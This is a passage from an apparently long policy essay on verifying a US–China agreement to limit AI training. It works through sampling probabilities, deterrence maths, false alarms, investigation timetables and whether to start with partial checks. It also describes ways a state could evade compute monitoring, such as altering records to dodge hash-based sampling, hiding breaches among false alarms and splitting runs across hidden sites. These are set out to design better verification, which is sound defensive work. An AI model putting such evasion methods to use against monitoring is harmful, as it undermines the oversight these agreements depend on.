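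A missile can stay in service for decades, while chip makers introduce new products every year or two. If AI experts took as long as the Group of Scientific Experts, they would have to adapt their methods to perhaps ten or more generations of chips. Limits on computing would need revising too, because the computing needed for a given AI ability falls every year. The IAEA bases its inspections on 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb, and although critics argue that a bomb needs less, that amount doesn't fall every year.

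Finally, the two sides may not want the same thing. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both countries accepted rough parity and knew each could destroy the other. He considers a fairly modest AI agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. Both might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last. But a country that believed getting ahead would give it a permanent advantage would have little reason to join, because early warning would help its rival catch up.

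## How much cheating would incomplete verification catch, and who settles an alarm?

An incomplete verification system can still catch some cheating, and basic probability gives a rough estimate of how much. Nobody has measured detection rates for a real AI agreement, so most of the numbers here are illustrative. They help show which gaps matter most, and how a system that detects cheating can fail if the two sides disagree about what an alarm means.

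### What a random sample can find

Suppose the company with 10,000 chips logs ten million answers a day, and 0.1% of them secretly came from an unapproved model. If f is the share of records in breach and n is the number of records that the verifier picks independently at random, its chance of finding at least one breach is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.1%, 3,000 picks give the verifier about a 95% chance of finding a breach, while 300 picks give about a 26% chance. The verifier would need about 3,000 picks for that 95% chance whether the company logged ten million answers or ten billion, so the share of records it has to check shrinks as the company grows.

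Cankaya applies this reasoning to 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. He assumes the verifier has 100 GPUs running the 2024 zero-knowledge system, which takes 803 seconds per proof, so it could check about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. But 0.028% is about 4.8 million requests, enough for a large fraud campaign, so sampling is much better at ruling out widespread cheating than rare but harmful cheating.

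The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every breach it picks. If it recognises only half of them, 3,000 picks have about a 78% chance of success instead of 95%. The chance is zero, however many records the verifier checks, if the company has found a way to make false records pass every test or if the job never entered the log.

Catching a secret training run requires a different kind of sample, because the run may appear as a single log entry among millions. Suppose the company labels a training job as inference, and the job takes up 5% of the cluster's chip-hours. Sixty random log entries would almost certainly miss it. But if the verifier picks 60 random chip-hours and checks what the chips were doing, there is about a 95% chance that at least one was spent on the job.

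The company also mustn't be able to influence which records are chosen. This is harder to ensure if the company keeps only a sample of its records to protect customers' privacy. Suppose it keeps only the records whose hashes fall in an agreed range. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat could then make tiny changes to a forbidden record, such as an image, until the record's hash fell outside the range. They suggest that the company hand over all the hashes and let the verifier choose which records the company must keep.

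Sampling can't find unlogged jobs, but compute accounting can limit their size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre would list what its chips did, let the verifier check the list, and then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The company's cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the smallest forbidden run needed 5 million, the verifier would have to account for at least 16.6 million. Several data centres could still combine their unexplained hours, so Scher and Thiergart think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

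### Adding more checks

If three independent checks each catch half of all breaches, a breach has to escape all three, and together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%

Three checks that each catch 50% of cheating would together catch 87.5% if they failed independently, but only 50% if they always failed together. Real systems would probably fall in between. For example, if one corrupt guard could disable all three checks, and cheats recruited that guard one time in five, the checks would catch 80% of 87.5%, or 70%. Adding a fourth check that the same guard could disable would help less than preventing any one person from reaching all the equipment.

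Whistleblowing illustrates how much independence matters. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. If 200 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. If the company told only 20 people, the chance would fall to about 18%, and it could fall further if the company picked those 20 for their loyalty.

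A verifier can make reporting safer. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier secures, where everyone stays for the same length of time. A whistleblower could then speak privately without standing out. To discourage invented allegations, the verifier could pay rewards only after confirming a report independently.

Extra checks help only if they cover the route the cheater takes. If a system catches 95% of violations at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones, and cheaters therefore use hidden sites, it will catch about 30% overall. Raising the detection rate at known sites to 99% would change nothing, while raising it at hidden sites to 50% would bring the overall rate to about 50%.

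The cheat could spread the work over ten small hidden sites instead of one large one. If each had a 10% chance of discovery, the verifier would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one, more than double the 30% chance of finding the single large site. Spreading out helps the cheat only if each site's chance of discovery falls below about 3.5%. It might, since a small data centre uses less power and needs fewer staff.

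### When the risk of being caught deters cheating

A 30% chance of detection may be enough to prevent cheating if getting caught has serious consequences. The MIRI-published design relies on this when it treats both sides as covert adversaries, an idea from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell studied parties who want to compute something together without revealing their private data. Protecting such a computation against a cheat who will try anything takes a lot of computing, but assuming that everyone follows the instructions is unrealistic. They argued that many businesses and governments fall between these extremes, because they are willing to cheat but are deterred by the embarrassment of getting caught.

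Their definition requires a system to detect any attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor. In their basic method, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a program, and the other opens one at random to inspect it, then uses the remaining copy. A party that has tampered with one copy has a 50% chance of getting caught. With ten copies, the chance rises to 90%. Some cheating may succeed, but the two-copy version is practical because it takes only about twice as much work as a method that assumes everyone obeys the rules.

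The chance of detection that an AI agreement needs depends on the stakes. Let q be the chance of detection, G the gain from successful cheating and C the cost of getting caught. A cheat gains G with probability 1 − q and loses C with probability q, so cheating doesn't pay on average when

qC > (1 − q)G

| Chance of detection | Cost of getting caught must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
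| 30% | 2.3 times the gain |
| 50% | The gain |
| 95% | 0.05 times the gain |

This calculation assumes that a cheat who gets caught loses the gain. But a country that has already finished a forbidden model may keep it and accept the punishment. To deter that country, the chance of detection multiplied by the punishment must exceed the gain (qC > G). At a 30% chance of detection, the punishment has to exceed 3.3 times the gain.

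The cheat also has to believe that punishment will follow. Baker and colleagues list responses such as sanctions, export controls, ending one's own compliance, and cyber or military attacks. All of these can hurt the country that uses them, so a cheat may expect that country to back down. If the cheat thinks detection will lead to punishment only half the time, the penalty has to be twice as large, or about 4.7 times the gain.

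Deterrence fails if the gain looks decisive. A government that expects a secret AI project to give it permanent military superiority may not fear any penalty its rival could credibly threaten. The same is true if it believes that the rival is already cheating and that obeying the agreement means certain defeat. Deterrence also depends on the government's own estimate of its chances of being caught, so a state that has secretly found a flaw in the monitoring equipment won't be deterred by the official detection rate.

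### Which alarms are real?

In Aumann and Lindell's definition, the system flags a party only if that party cheated, but real monitoring equipment will sometimes flag honest companies. If it makes one million checks a day and one in 100,000 checks of honest activity produces a mismatch, the two governments will face ten false alarms a day. If the checks also catch one real breach a week, only one alarm in 71 will be genuine. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

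False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country gains less from obeying the rules if it may be punished anyway. Suppose a cheating country has a 30% chance of punishment and an honest one has a 10% chance. Cheating then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk of punishment, and the penalty needed to deter it is 3.5 times the gain from cheating, up from 2.3 times if there were no false alarms.

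Random hardware faults probably wouldn't cause many of these alarms. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of temporary memory errors. One found at most one error per billion hours of a memory device's operation, and the other found at most 30. At the higher rate, 10,000 devices would produce about one error every four and a half months. An AI chip contains several memory devices, but even with ten per chip, 10,000 chips would produce only about one error every two weeks. Wrong settings, software differences and mistaken judgements by inspector agents are more likely causes. Engineers can often trace these and stop them from happening again.

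The type of alarm affects where investigators should look first.

| Alarm | Possible innocent cause | Possible cheating | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data are missing or don't match their hash | Damaged storage | The company deleted or altered a record | Demand a backup copy |
| The result doesn't reproduce | The company recorded the wrong software version | A different job ran | Repeat the job with corrected settings |
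| The two sides' computers disagree | A faulty computer or a software error | Either side programmed its computer to give a false answer | Compare both with the third party's computer |

A company should face the same penalty for missing data as for a proven breach, because otherwise a cheat could delete the evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can similarly presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. The company can protect itself by keeping copies in several places. A disagreement between computers is different, because the verifier may be at fault. The verifier could program its computer to raise false alarms so that it can demand more of the company's secrets.

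A cheat might also try to hide its violations among the false alarms, as a commenter on Cankaya's draft warned. Counting alarms over a longer period makes this harder. If the system normally produces ten false alarms a day, random variation could easily produce 12 on any one day. Over 30 days, the verifier would expect about 300 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 17. A cheat who added two a day would raise the total to about 360, which would be very unlikely by chance.

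This method depends on knowing the normal rate of alarms. A company could run unreliable software during the trial period so that the verifier comes to expect more alarms. The two governments should therefore measure the rate on equipment that both have checked, and investigate the causes of false alarms even when each one seems harmless. Counting alarms also won't reveal a cheat who needs to break the rules only once.

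### Who caused the breach?

Even a confirmed mismatch doesn't show who was responsible. A developer might have lied to its cloud provider, an employee might have acted alone, or the government might have ordered it. The other side must also be able to prove its accusation to third countries without publishing confidential records.

Cryptographers have studied a narrower version of this problem. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes systems in which an honest party can produce a certificate proving that a particular party cheated. Anyone can check the certificate without learning the honest parties' private data. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) adds the requirement that nobody can use such a certificate to frame an honest party.

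An AI agreement could imitate this by having the company sign its hashes and all the computers in the sealed audit room sign the verdict. Other countries could then check the signatures without seeing the model. But if the computers disagreed, there would be no joint verdict to sign. If data were missing, the company might claim that it had never received the request. Sending every request and reply through a log kept by a third party would show whether it had. A signature identifies only a cryptographic key, so investigators would have to find out who had used it.

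Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, as a way to tell a company's violation from a government's. Providers and host governments should usually notice a breach before a foreign verifier does. If a cloud provider reports a customer, suspicion falls on the customer, but a provider that stays silent may be complicit.

This is useful evidence but not proof. A skilled customer might deceive an honest provider. A guilty government could wait until inspectors were close to the truth and then report an expendable company. An agreement could give less weight to reports that arrive after an alarm, but a government might have discovered the violation only because of the alarm.

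### From an alarm to a decision

Cankaya leaves out the details of the investigation procedure that his draft calls for, because they are partly political. Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful steps, from requests for clarification to pauses and penalties, and a workable procedure would also need deadlines. Here is one possible timetable:

| Days after the alarm | Who acts | What happens | What the verifier learns |
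|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The sealed room's computers | They repeat the check | Whether the mismatch remains |
| 1–4 | The company | It explains the mismatch and may correct its settings once | The explanation and the new result |
| 4–14 | A joint technical commission | It checks more records from the same chips and interviews staff | The results of the extra checks |
| 14–24 | Named inspectors from both sides | They read the disputed records on site | Limited confidential details |
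| 24–30 | A political council | It decides whether a breach occurred | The decision and its reasons |

The early steps have to settle nearly all the alarms. Ten false alarms a day is about 300 a month. If repeating the check resolved 90% of them and the company's explanations resolved 90% of the rest, the commission would have to investigate only three a month.

#### The joint commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their nuclear agreements. Baker and colleagues quote an arms control study that recommended such commissions, with expert members who deal promptly with ambiguous events. Members of a permanent commission already know each other and the equipment when a serious alarm arrives.

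The commission could investigate by sampling more heavily from the suspicious chips. Similarly, when the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings are unclear, it remeasures a nuclear facility's whole inventory. Remeasuring is slow and expensive, which gives the operator a reason to keep good records.

If the extra samples don't settle the matter, the sealed room could release more than a yes or no, though Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could expose an algorithm. They suggest that the company's own staff examine the records first, and that the verifier's inspectors read the company's code only as a later step. An accuser therefore gets more information as the evidence becomes more serious, but shouldn't be able to get the code just by raising an alarm.

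#### Challenge inspections

Some suspicions will concern a site that the other country never declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member's territory. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so a suspected country can't block one alone. But no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, so the procedure has had little practical testing.

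*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty restricting AI training that borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would settle disputes. The two could easily split over an accusation against one of them, so the result would depend on the rule for ties. Under the convention's voting rule, an inspection would go ahead unless both countries opposed it.

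That rule would protect the accuser, but the accuser could abuse it to search its rival's most sensitive buildings. A yearly limit on challenge inspections would reduce this risk, but the number can be hard to agree on, as it was in the argument over underground nuclear tests. The two countries could also use inspectors from a third country, although both would have to trust them.

#### Pauses and the final decision

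The draft treaty has a stricter rule for known data centres. If its technical body decides that current methods can't provide enough assurance about how a data centre's chips are used, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This gives the owner a strong reason to help settle a dispute quickly, but the verifier could exploit the rule by causing a technical disagreement to shut down a competitor.

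At $2 per chip-hour, switching off our company's 10,000 chips would cost about $480,000 a day, or $14.4 million for a 30-day investigation. The agreement could limit a pause to the suspicious part of the cluster and compensate the company if the alarm proved false. Compensation would also make the accuser more careful about demanding a pause.

Technical experts should establish the facts, but governments have to decide what to do about them. Nuclear safeguards already divide the work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. An AI council could publish the commission's findings even if council members disagreed about the response. Other countries could then judge the evidence for themselves, and a guilty country couldn't suppress the findings by voting against a penalty.

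Some cases will remain unclear after 30 days. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for these, so that a country can't get away with a large violation by splitting it into several ambiguous ones. For example, the council could require more frequent checks after a second unexplained loss of data and suspend some of the country's chip imports after a fourth. These measures would sometimes punish an honest but careless operator, so the operator should be able to reverse the early penalties by improving its records.

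### Would the decision come in time?

A training run may finish before the procedure for settling an alarm does. If a company's secret run lasts 90 days and the procedure takes 30, a first alarm on day 20 leads to a decision on day 50, while the model is still training, but a first alarm on day 70 leads to a decision ten days after the model is finished. By then the company may have copied the model, and switching off the original chips doesn't delete the copies. Sending a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes only about 13 minutes.

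Suppose the monitoring has a 1% chance of noticing the run on any given day. The chance of an alarm at some point in the 90 days is about 60%. But only an alarm in the first 60 days leaves time for the full procedure, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

Cutting the procedure to ten days would raise this to about 55%. A pause would help more, because the run can't continue while investigators work. The two governments therefore have to choose between stopping some legitimate jobs early and letting some forbidden models be completed. A reasonable compromise would be to pause only when the unexplained work is large enough to matter and repeating the check hasn't removed the mismatch.

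More frequent checks would also raise alarms sooner. Baker and colleagues estimate that, for most methods, cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, so checking every three days instead of every three months would cost about 30 times as much. They add that saving a few hours is of little use if the political discussions take days.

The time available also depends on the rule. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If our company's chips worked at 40% of the peak rate used earlier, the cluster would pass that limit in about three days, long before the commission finished its work. Their draft treaty therefore relies on continuous monitoring inside data centres. Outside monitored sites, it would forbid groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips working at that rate would take about five years to reach the limit, although a cheat could shorten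 this by linking many small groups.

Scher and colleagues also consider breakout time, meaning how long a group would need to create a superintelligence after it started trying. Verification can prevent this only if detecting the attempt, reaching a decision and stopping the work take less time than the breakout. Their draft would allow limits on chip production so that no country could stockpile enough spare chips for a quick breakout. But better algorithms would shorten the time again, and nobody knows how long a breakout would take.

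Harack and colleagues suggest locking a finished model with a key from each side, which would give investigators more time. But this wouldn't work for a secret run, because the company would never submit the model for locking.

Late detection can still be useful when the forbidden act is a particular use of an approved model. A fraud campaign may be over before anybody samples its records, but the threat of later punishment can discourage the next one. Cankaya notes that investigators can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater could be caught by methods that don't exist yet.

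The company would have to keep its records long enough for this to work. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model, so privacy is the bigger obstacle. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days, especially when checks find nothing wrong. That would reduce the harm from a leak, but investigators could no longer return to the records if a whistleblower came forward months later.

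## Should an agreement wait for a complete verifier?

Suppose the United States and China could agree in 2027 to cap training runs at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and check samples of inference by re-running them. But nobody could yet confirm a large training run without seeing its secrets, and neither government could be sure of finding a hidden data centre. The governments could wait until engineers solve these problems, or sign now and add better checks later. They could also switch their data centres off and reopen them as the checks improve.

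### The case for waiting

A weak check can do more harm than no check if a government trusts it too much. Imagine that US officials see a 30% chance that China is running a forbidden job at a monitored site. They believe that their monitor would catch such a job half the time, and it raises no alarm. Ignoring false alarms, they should lower their estimate to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

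But if Chinese engineers can fool the monitor every time, the lack of an alarm is not evidence of compliance, and the chance is still 30%. Kimpson's current sensor could fail this way if the chip ran training during the reference recording. Officials who believed the 18% figure might move intelligence analysts to other work or delay their own defences.

Leaked secrets also can't be taken back. Replacing a faulty network tap won't recover model weights that have already leaked. Even dull records may become revealing. Daley points out that a state has to consider what a rival could use future AI systems to infer from stored data. A list of chip failures may look harmless in 2027, but some years later a rival might combine it with power readings and hiring records to work out how quickly the country could build a new model in a crisis.

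Early equipment may also be hard to replace, because the method chips use to sign attestations is partly built into the hardware. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Long hashes could probably stay in use after this change, but many current signature methods couldn't. If an agreement already required one of those signature methods, a cheat might eventually forge attestations from every chip that used it. Amending the agreement could be as slow as replacing the hardware, because the side that benefits from a weakness would have to consent.

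Opponents of limits also fear that a country that obeys them will fall behind one that cheats. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns that other countries would use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. It also considers arms control, with its weapons counts and caps, the wrong model for AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. That is a good reason to doubt that a cap on computing would settle the competition, but counting chips could still be useful because they are one of the things countries compete over.

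How far a country that complies would fall behind one that cheats depends partly on how much the cheating country learns from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods already proven by American companies, and may benefit from stolen secrets. Because a US slowdown would leave them less to copy, ChinaTalk expects restrictions on American computing to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. This makes one undetected Chinese training run less alarming, at least during a short slowdown. A slowdown lasting several years would give China more time to develop its own methods.

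China also has reason to worry about hidden American computing. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites an estimate that China has one-seventh as much computing power as the United States. If inspectors could account for 95% of the computing in each country, the remaining 5% in the United States would equal 35% of China's total. China would therefore face a much larger possible breach than the United States would.

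Arms-control negotiators are sceptical too, according to Gladstone AI, a firm that has assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed leading negotiators for a post called *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects serious talks between the two presidents only after an AI accident has killed people. The United States would then need to confirm that China had stopped, and he says "today we do not have the verification technology" to do this with confidence.

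The Senate may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. The 1972 agreement that limited US and Soviet missile launchers took effect after ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress approved it. A president can also make some agreements alone, although the next president can abandon them as easily. The missing technology is a harder obstacle. But the Harrises conclude that the United States should prepare its enforcement tools before the accident, which is a reason to build and test equipment now, even without an agreement.

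### The case for starting with partial checks

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can replace missing technology. If no meter can show whether groups of chips are training a model together, inspectors can remove the fast cables that connect them. The mechanisms in their report include limits on the bandwidth between chips.

A rough calculation shows why this could work. When several groups of chips train one model, they normally exchange an adjustment for every weight after each step. For a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, each exchange is one terabyte. Over a link of one gigabit per second, that would take about 2.2 hours, so the exchanges in a run of 500,000 steps would take about 127 years. A cheat could cut this to about 93 days by exchanging adjustments only every 500 steps, though this might make the model worse. Inspectors would therefore have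 to set a much lower limit on the link's speed. They would also have to return often to check that nobody had put the cables back.

This method needs little new equipment, but it requires a government to let a rival's specialists handle the wiring of its most valuable computers. A government that refuses this access will still have to wait for better tools.

Harack and colleagues found that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Confidential computing already makes this possible on a limited scale for less sensitive computations. An agreement could therefore start with commercial services and add military computing later, although until then a government could hide a forbidden run in its military computing.

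Amodo describes verification as a ladder, on which tools gradually become harder to fool and able to confirm more precise claims. It gives these examples of what a data centre might have to prove:

- It is doing only inference, with no training.
- It is serving a particular model that has passed certain tests.
- It is training a model with agreed code and data.

Some tools can help verify all of these claims, while others suit only one. Amodo therefore wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most to them, and it would combine the tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. The firm builds verification equipment, so it has a reason to be optimistic about the field. But its approach is practical, because a government can use a tool for one claim before engineers have worked out how to verify the others.

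Complete verification is also an unusually high standard for an international agreement. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. It considers leaving out oversight a fragile choice, though, because an agreement with no means of enforcement has nothing to slow its collapse when trust declines.

During the wait, both countries can train any model they are able to, and neither has a right to see what the other is doing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two researchers' estimates of the chance that rapid progress will produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil says about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo says more than 50%. A three-year wait from December 2026 would end after that date. These are two people's guesses, but even on Erdil's lower one, a government that waits takes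 a serious risk, a one-in-five chance that the complete verifier would arrive after the systems it was most needed for.

Preparing for limits is easier to support than imposing them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the harms. They still want the US government to speed up the development of verification technology, because the kind of slowdown they prefer would be impossible without preparation. Funding the tools would let governments decide later whether to impose limits, without committing any of them now.

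A government could also start with domestic regulation and then expand it into international coordination, an approach that *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests may be good. Lifland and colleagues expect a US slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work. This disagreement matters less for testing equipment, because a US regulator could try out meters and audit procedures on American companies without admitting foreign inspectors, whether or not it limited what those companies trained.

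### Shutting the data centres down first

If both governments wanted to stop training immediately, they could avoid most of the difficult measurements by switching data centres off. Inspectors can confirm that the chips have no power, and satellites can look for heat at undeclared sites. David (in Somerville) expects this kind of treaty if governments sign one today. He thinks such a treaty would be less costly, and therefore more likely, if the tools for reopening the data centres were closer to ready.

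The cost would be very high at first. At $2 per chip-hour, idling a million chips would mean losing $48 million worth of computing a day, or about $17.5 billion a year. Customers would lose every service that ran on those chips, including services with no connection to the danger.

A shutdown would, however, give inspectors a clean starting point. Amodo estimates that erasing a machine and its disks takes more than a day, which is a problem for a working data centre but not for one that is already off. Inspectors could also supervise the chips as they restarted and record how much current each permitted job drew. They would then know that nobody had corrupted the reference recording. The risk of such corruption is the main weakness of Kimpson's method.

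The data centres could reopen in stages, resuming each kind of work once tools existed to check it. Inference with approved models could return first, with slow links between groups of chips and checks that re-run a random sample of the logged answers. Training could return later, once the two sides had a reliable way to check that it followed the declared code and data. Hidden sites would remain a risk throughout, and a secret cluster would be worth more to a cheat while everyone else's chips were off.

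Either government could also misuse its say over reopening. The one that depended less on AI services could keep finding faults in the other's data centres. Data centre owners, losing money every day, would press their own governments to accept weak checks. The two governments could reduce both problems by agreeing on the tests for reopening before they switched anything off.

#### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a scenario for a much longer agreement, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists what the plan would require of the industry. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections. A data centre that trained AI would publish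 basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and somebody would have to be able to prove that it ran the code it claimed to run. Eventually, the chips would have cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time.

Astral Codex Ten compares these rules to US controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also have to register and accept inspections, and guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison works well for registration and inspections, but drug regulation has no equivalent of a halt switch, which would let a rival government shut down a country's chips. The switch would need hardware that both sides trusted, which nobody has yet built, and a government might fear that its rival would use it in a war.

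Plan A would make one part of verification easier, because inspections need fewer safeguards against the theft of research that its owner has already published. Customers' data and military work would still need protection. Letting other companies catch up also addresses a political problem. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. But the United States would have to give up a lead that President Trump has said he wants to keep.

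Such a large concession may be possible only after a shock. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Economist that agreement on concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis", and Jeremie Harris expects something similar. If they are right, governments may want a shutdown within days and have to use whatever they have prepared. An up-to-date list of sites, trained inspectors and an agreed order for restarting would then be more useful than an advanced monitoring device still a year from completion.

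### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better monitoring could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries. Daley describes how it could have the opposite effect.

His example is a US–China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and how much data passes between them. The same information would reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis, and where the bottlenecks were. Better AI analysis would help the monitor find a forbidden run, but would also extract more of these secrets from the same data.

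The inspected country may react by sharing less. Its rival then becomes less certain that the country is obeying the rules, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more proof. More proof requires more access, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Before AI analysis improves | After it improves |
|---|---|---|
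| Detection with two kinds of data | 60% | 75% |
| Detection with three kinds of data | 80% | 90% |
| Kinds of data the inspected country will share | Three | Two |
| Detection its rival demands | 80% | 90% |
| Result | Agreement is possible | Agreement fails |

The monitor has improved at both levels of access, yet the two countries can no longer agree. They would fail to agree even if the rival still demanded only 80%, because the monitor now reaches 75% with two kinds of data.

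Some improvements avoid this problem. A zero-knowledge proof can make a verifier more confident about a claim without revealing more data, so it needn't frighten the inspected country into sharing less. Better analysis of satellite images or power records could still do so, because analysts can search them for anything. Researchers who want to make more agreements possible should favour tools like zero-knowledge proofs. But as Daley stresses, no cryptographic proof can determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

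#### Do Daley's remedies work?

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. The MIRI-published design partly achieves this, because the company receives a copy of every hash and both sides approve the format of the verdict.

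A narrow verdict can still leak information if the verifier can ask for it repeatedly. Suppose each verdict reveals only whether a company's total computing is above or below a limit, but the verifier can choose a new limit every time. By halving the remaining range with each request, it could narrow the total to 1/1,024 of the original range after ten verdicts. The agreement would have to fix the limit and the number of requests in advance. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six restricted verification tasks, but he cautions that it doesn't show a whole agreement could be protected from a state. Filtering also can't control what a rival's intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

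His next proposal is to test doubts about the system under agreed conditions. The two sides would decide beforehand which kinds of cheating to test, disclose who funded the work, have independent teams repeat it and publish the uncertainty in the results. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the sensitive tests. If a red team tried to hide 50 training runs and the monitor caught 45, the panel could report a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78 to 97%. Opponents could still call that too low, but they would find it harder to present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement was worthless.

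The estimate would apply only to the kinds of cheating that the red team tried, and, as Daley admits, it would not persuade anyone who distrusted the panel. The remedy is therefore most useful for people who are honestly unsure. A politician who would oppose the agreement at any detection rate will look for another objection.

Daley also wants governments, companies and independent scientists to begin joint tests before negotiators commit to fixed positions. The tests would run in short cycles and could start as separate national or unofficial projects. This looks like the most practical of his proposals, since it needs no treaty and exposes little if the teams use specially built test clusters. But each government may struggle to find a suitable partner in the other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing has no body with clear authority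 to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, while the new US evaluation process is voluntary, contested and incomplete.

Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it, and they can't create a shared interest in early warning where none exists.

### A simple comparison

The choice between starting now and waiting T years for a complete verifier depends on four other quantities. B is the yearly benefit of having an agreement during the wait. The yearly chance of an undetected breach is p, and L is the harm that such a breach adds compared with having no agreement. K is the one-time cost of lock-in, such as having to replace early equipment. Starting now is better when

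T(B − pL) > K

Suppose the wait is three years, with B = 10, L = 30 and K = 5 in any common unit of value. If p is 0.2, the left side is 3 × (10 − 6) = 12, which is more than 5, so the governments should start. If p is 0.35, the left side is 3 × (10 − 10.5) = −1.5, so they should wait. Waiting becomes the better choice when p rises above about 0.28.

If there is a 50% chance each year that one side attempts a breach, checks that catch 60% of attempts leave p at 0.2, and checks that catch 30% leave it at 0.35. With these numbers, starting the agreement is worthwhile if the checks catch more than about 44% of attempts. A complete verifier would have to catch far more, but nobody knows whether a real system would reach even 44% against a state.

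L is easy to overestimate. Without an agreement, a rival could carry out the same training run openly, so most of the danger from the model would still exist. L should include only the extra harm that comes from the honest side holding back or becoming less vigilant. If that side kept up its intelligence work and its own safety research, L might fall from 30 to 15. Starting would then be better even if p were 0.35, because 3 × (10 − 0.35 × 15) is about 14.

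A shorter wait can also reverse the answer. Asia Society expects the US–China process to take at least one to two years. If talks would take two of the three years anyway, insisting on a complete verifier would delay the agreement by only one more year. With T = 1 and p = 0.2, the left side falls to 4, below the lock-in cost of 5, so waiting is better. But if the agreement used replaceable equipment and the lock-in cost fell to 1, starting before the verifier is complete would again be better.

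The formula assumes that a complete verifier will exist after T years. Without an agreement, companies may have little reason to fund one or let engineers test it in their data centres, so a planned three-year wait could become ten. But a weak agreement might persuade governments that the problem is solved. The formula also treats p as fixed, but willingness to cheat depends on how good the checks appear.

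### Matching each commitment to the available checks

An agreement doesn't need the same checks for every commitment. The table ranks four commitments by how much verification each needs, starting with the least.

| Commitment | What the other side has to check | What could support it now |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Whether a reported incident happened, and whether the owner stopped it | Victims' records, interviews and committed logs |
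| Declare large training runs in advance | Whether a large run has started without a declaration | Chip counts, power readings, inspections and whistleblowers |
| Keep training below a computing cap | The total for every run and all linked jobs | Chip counts and partial re-execution, with important gaps |
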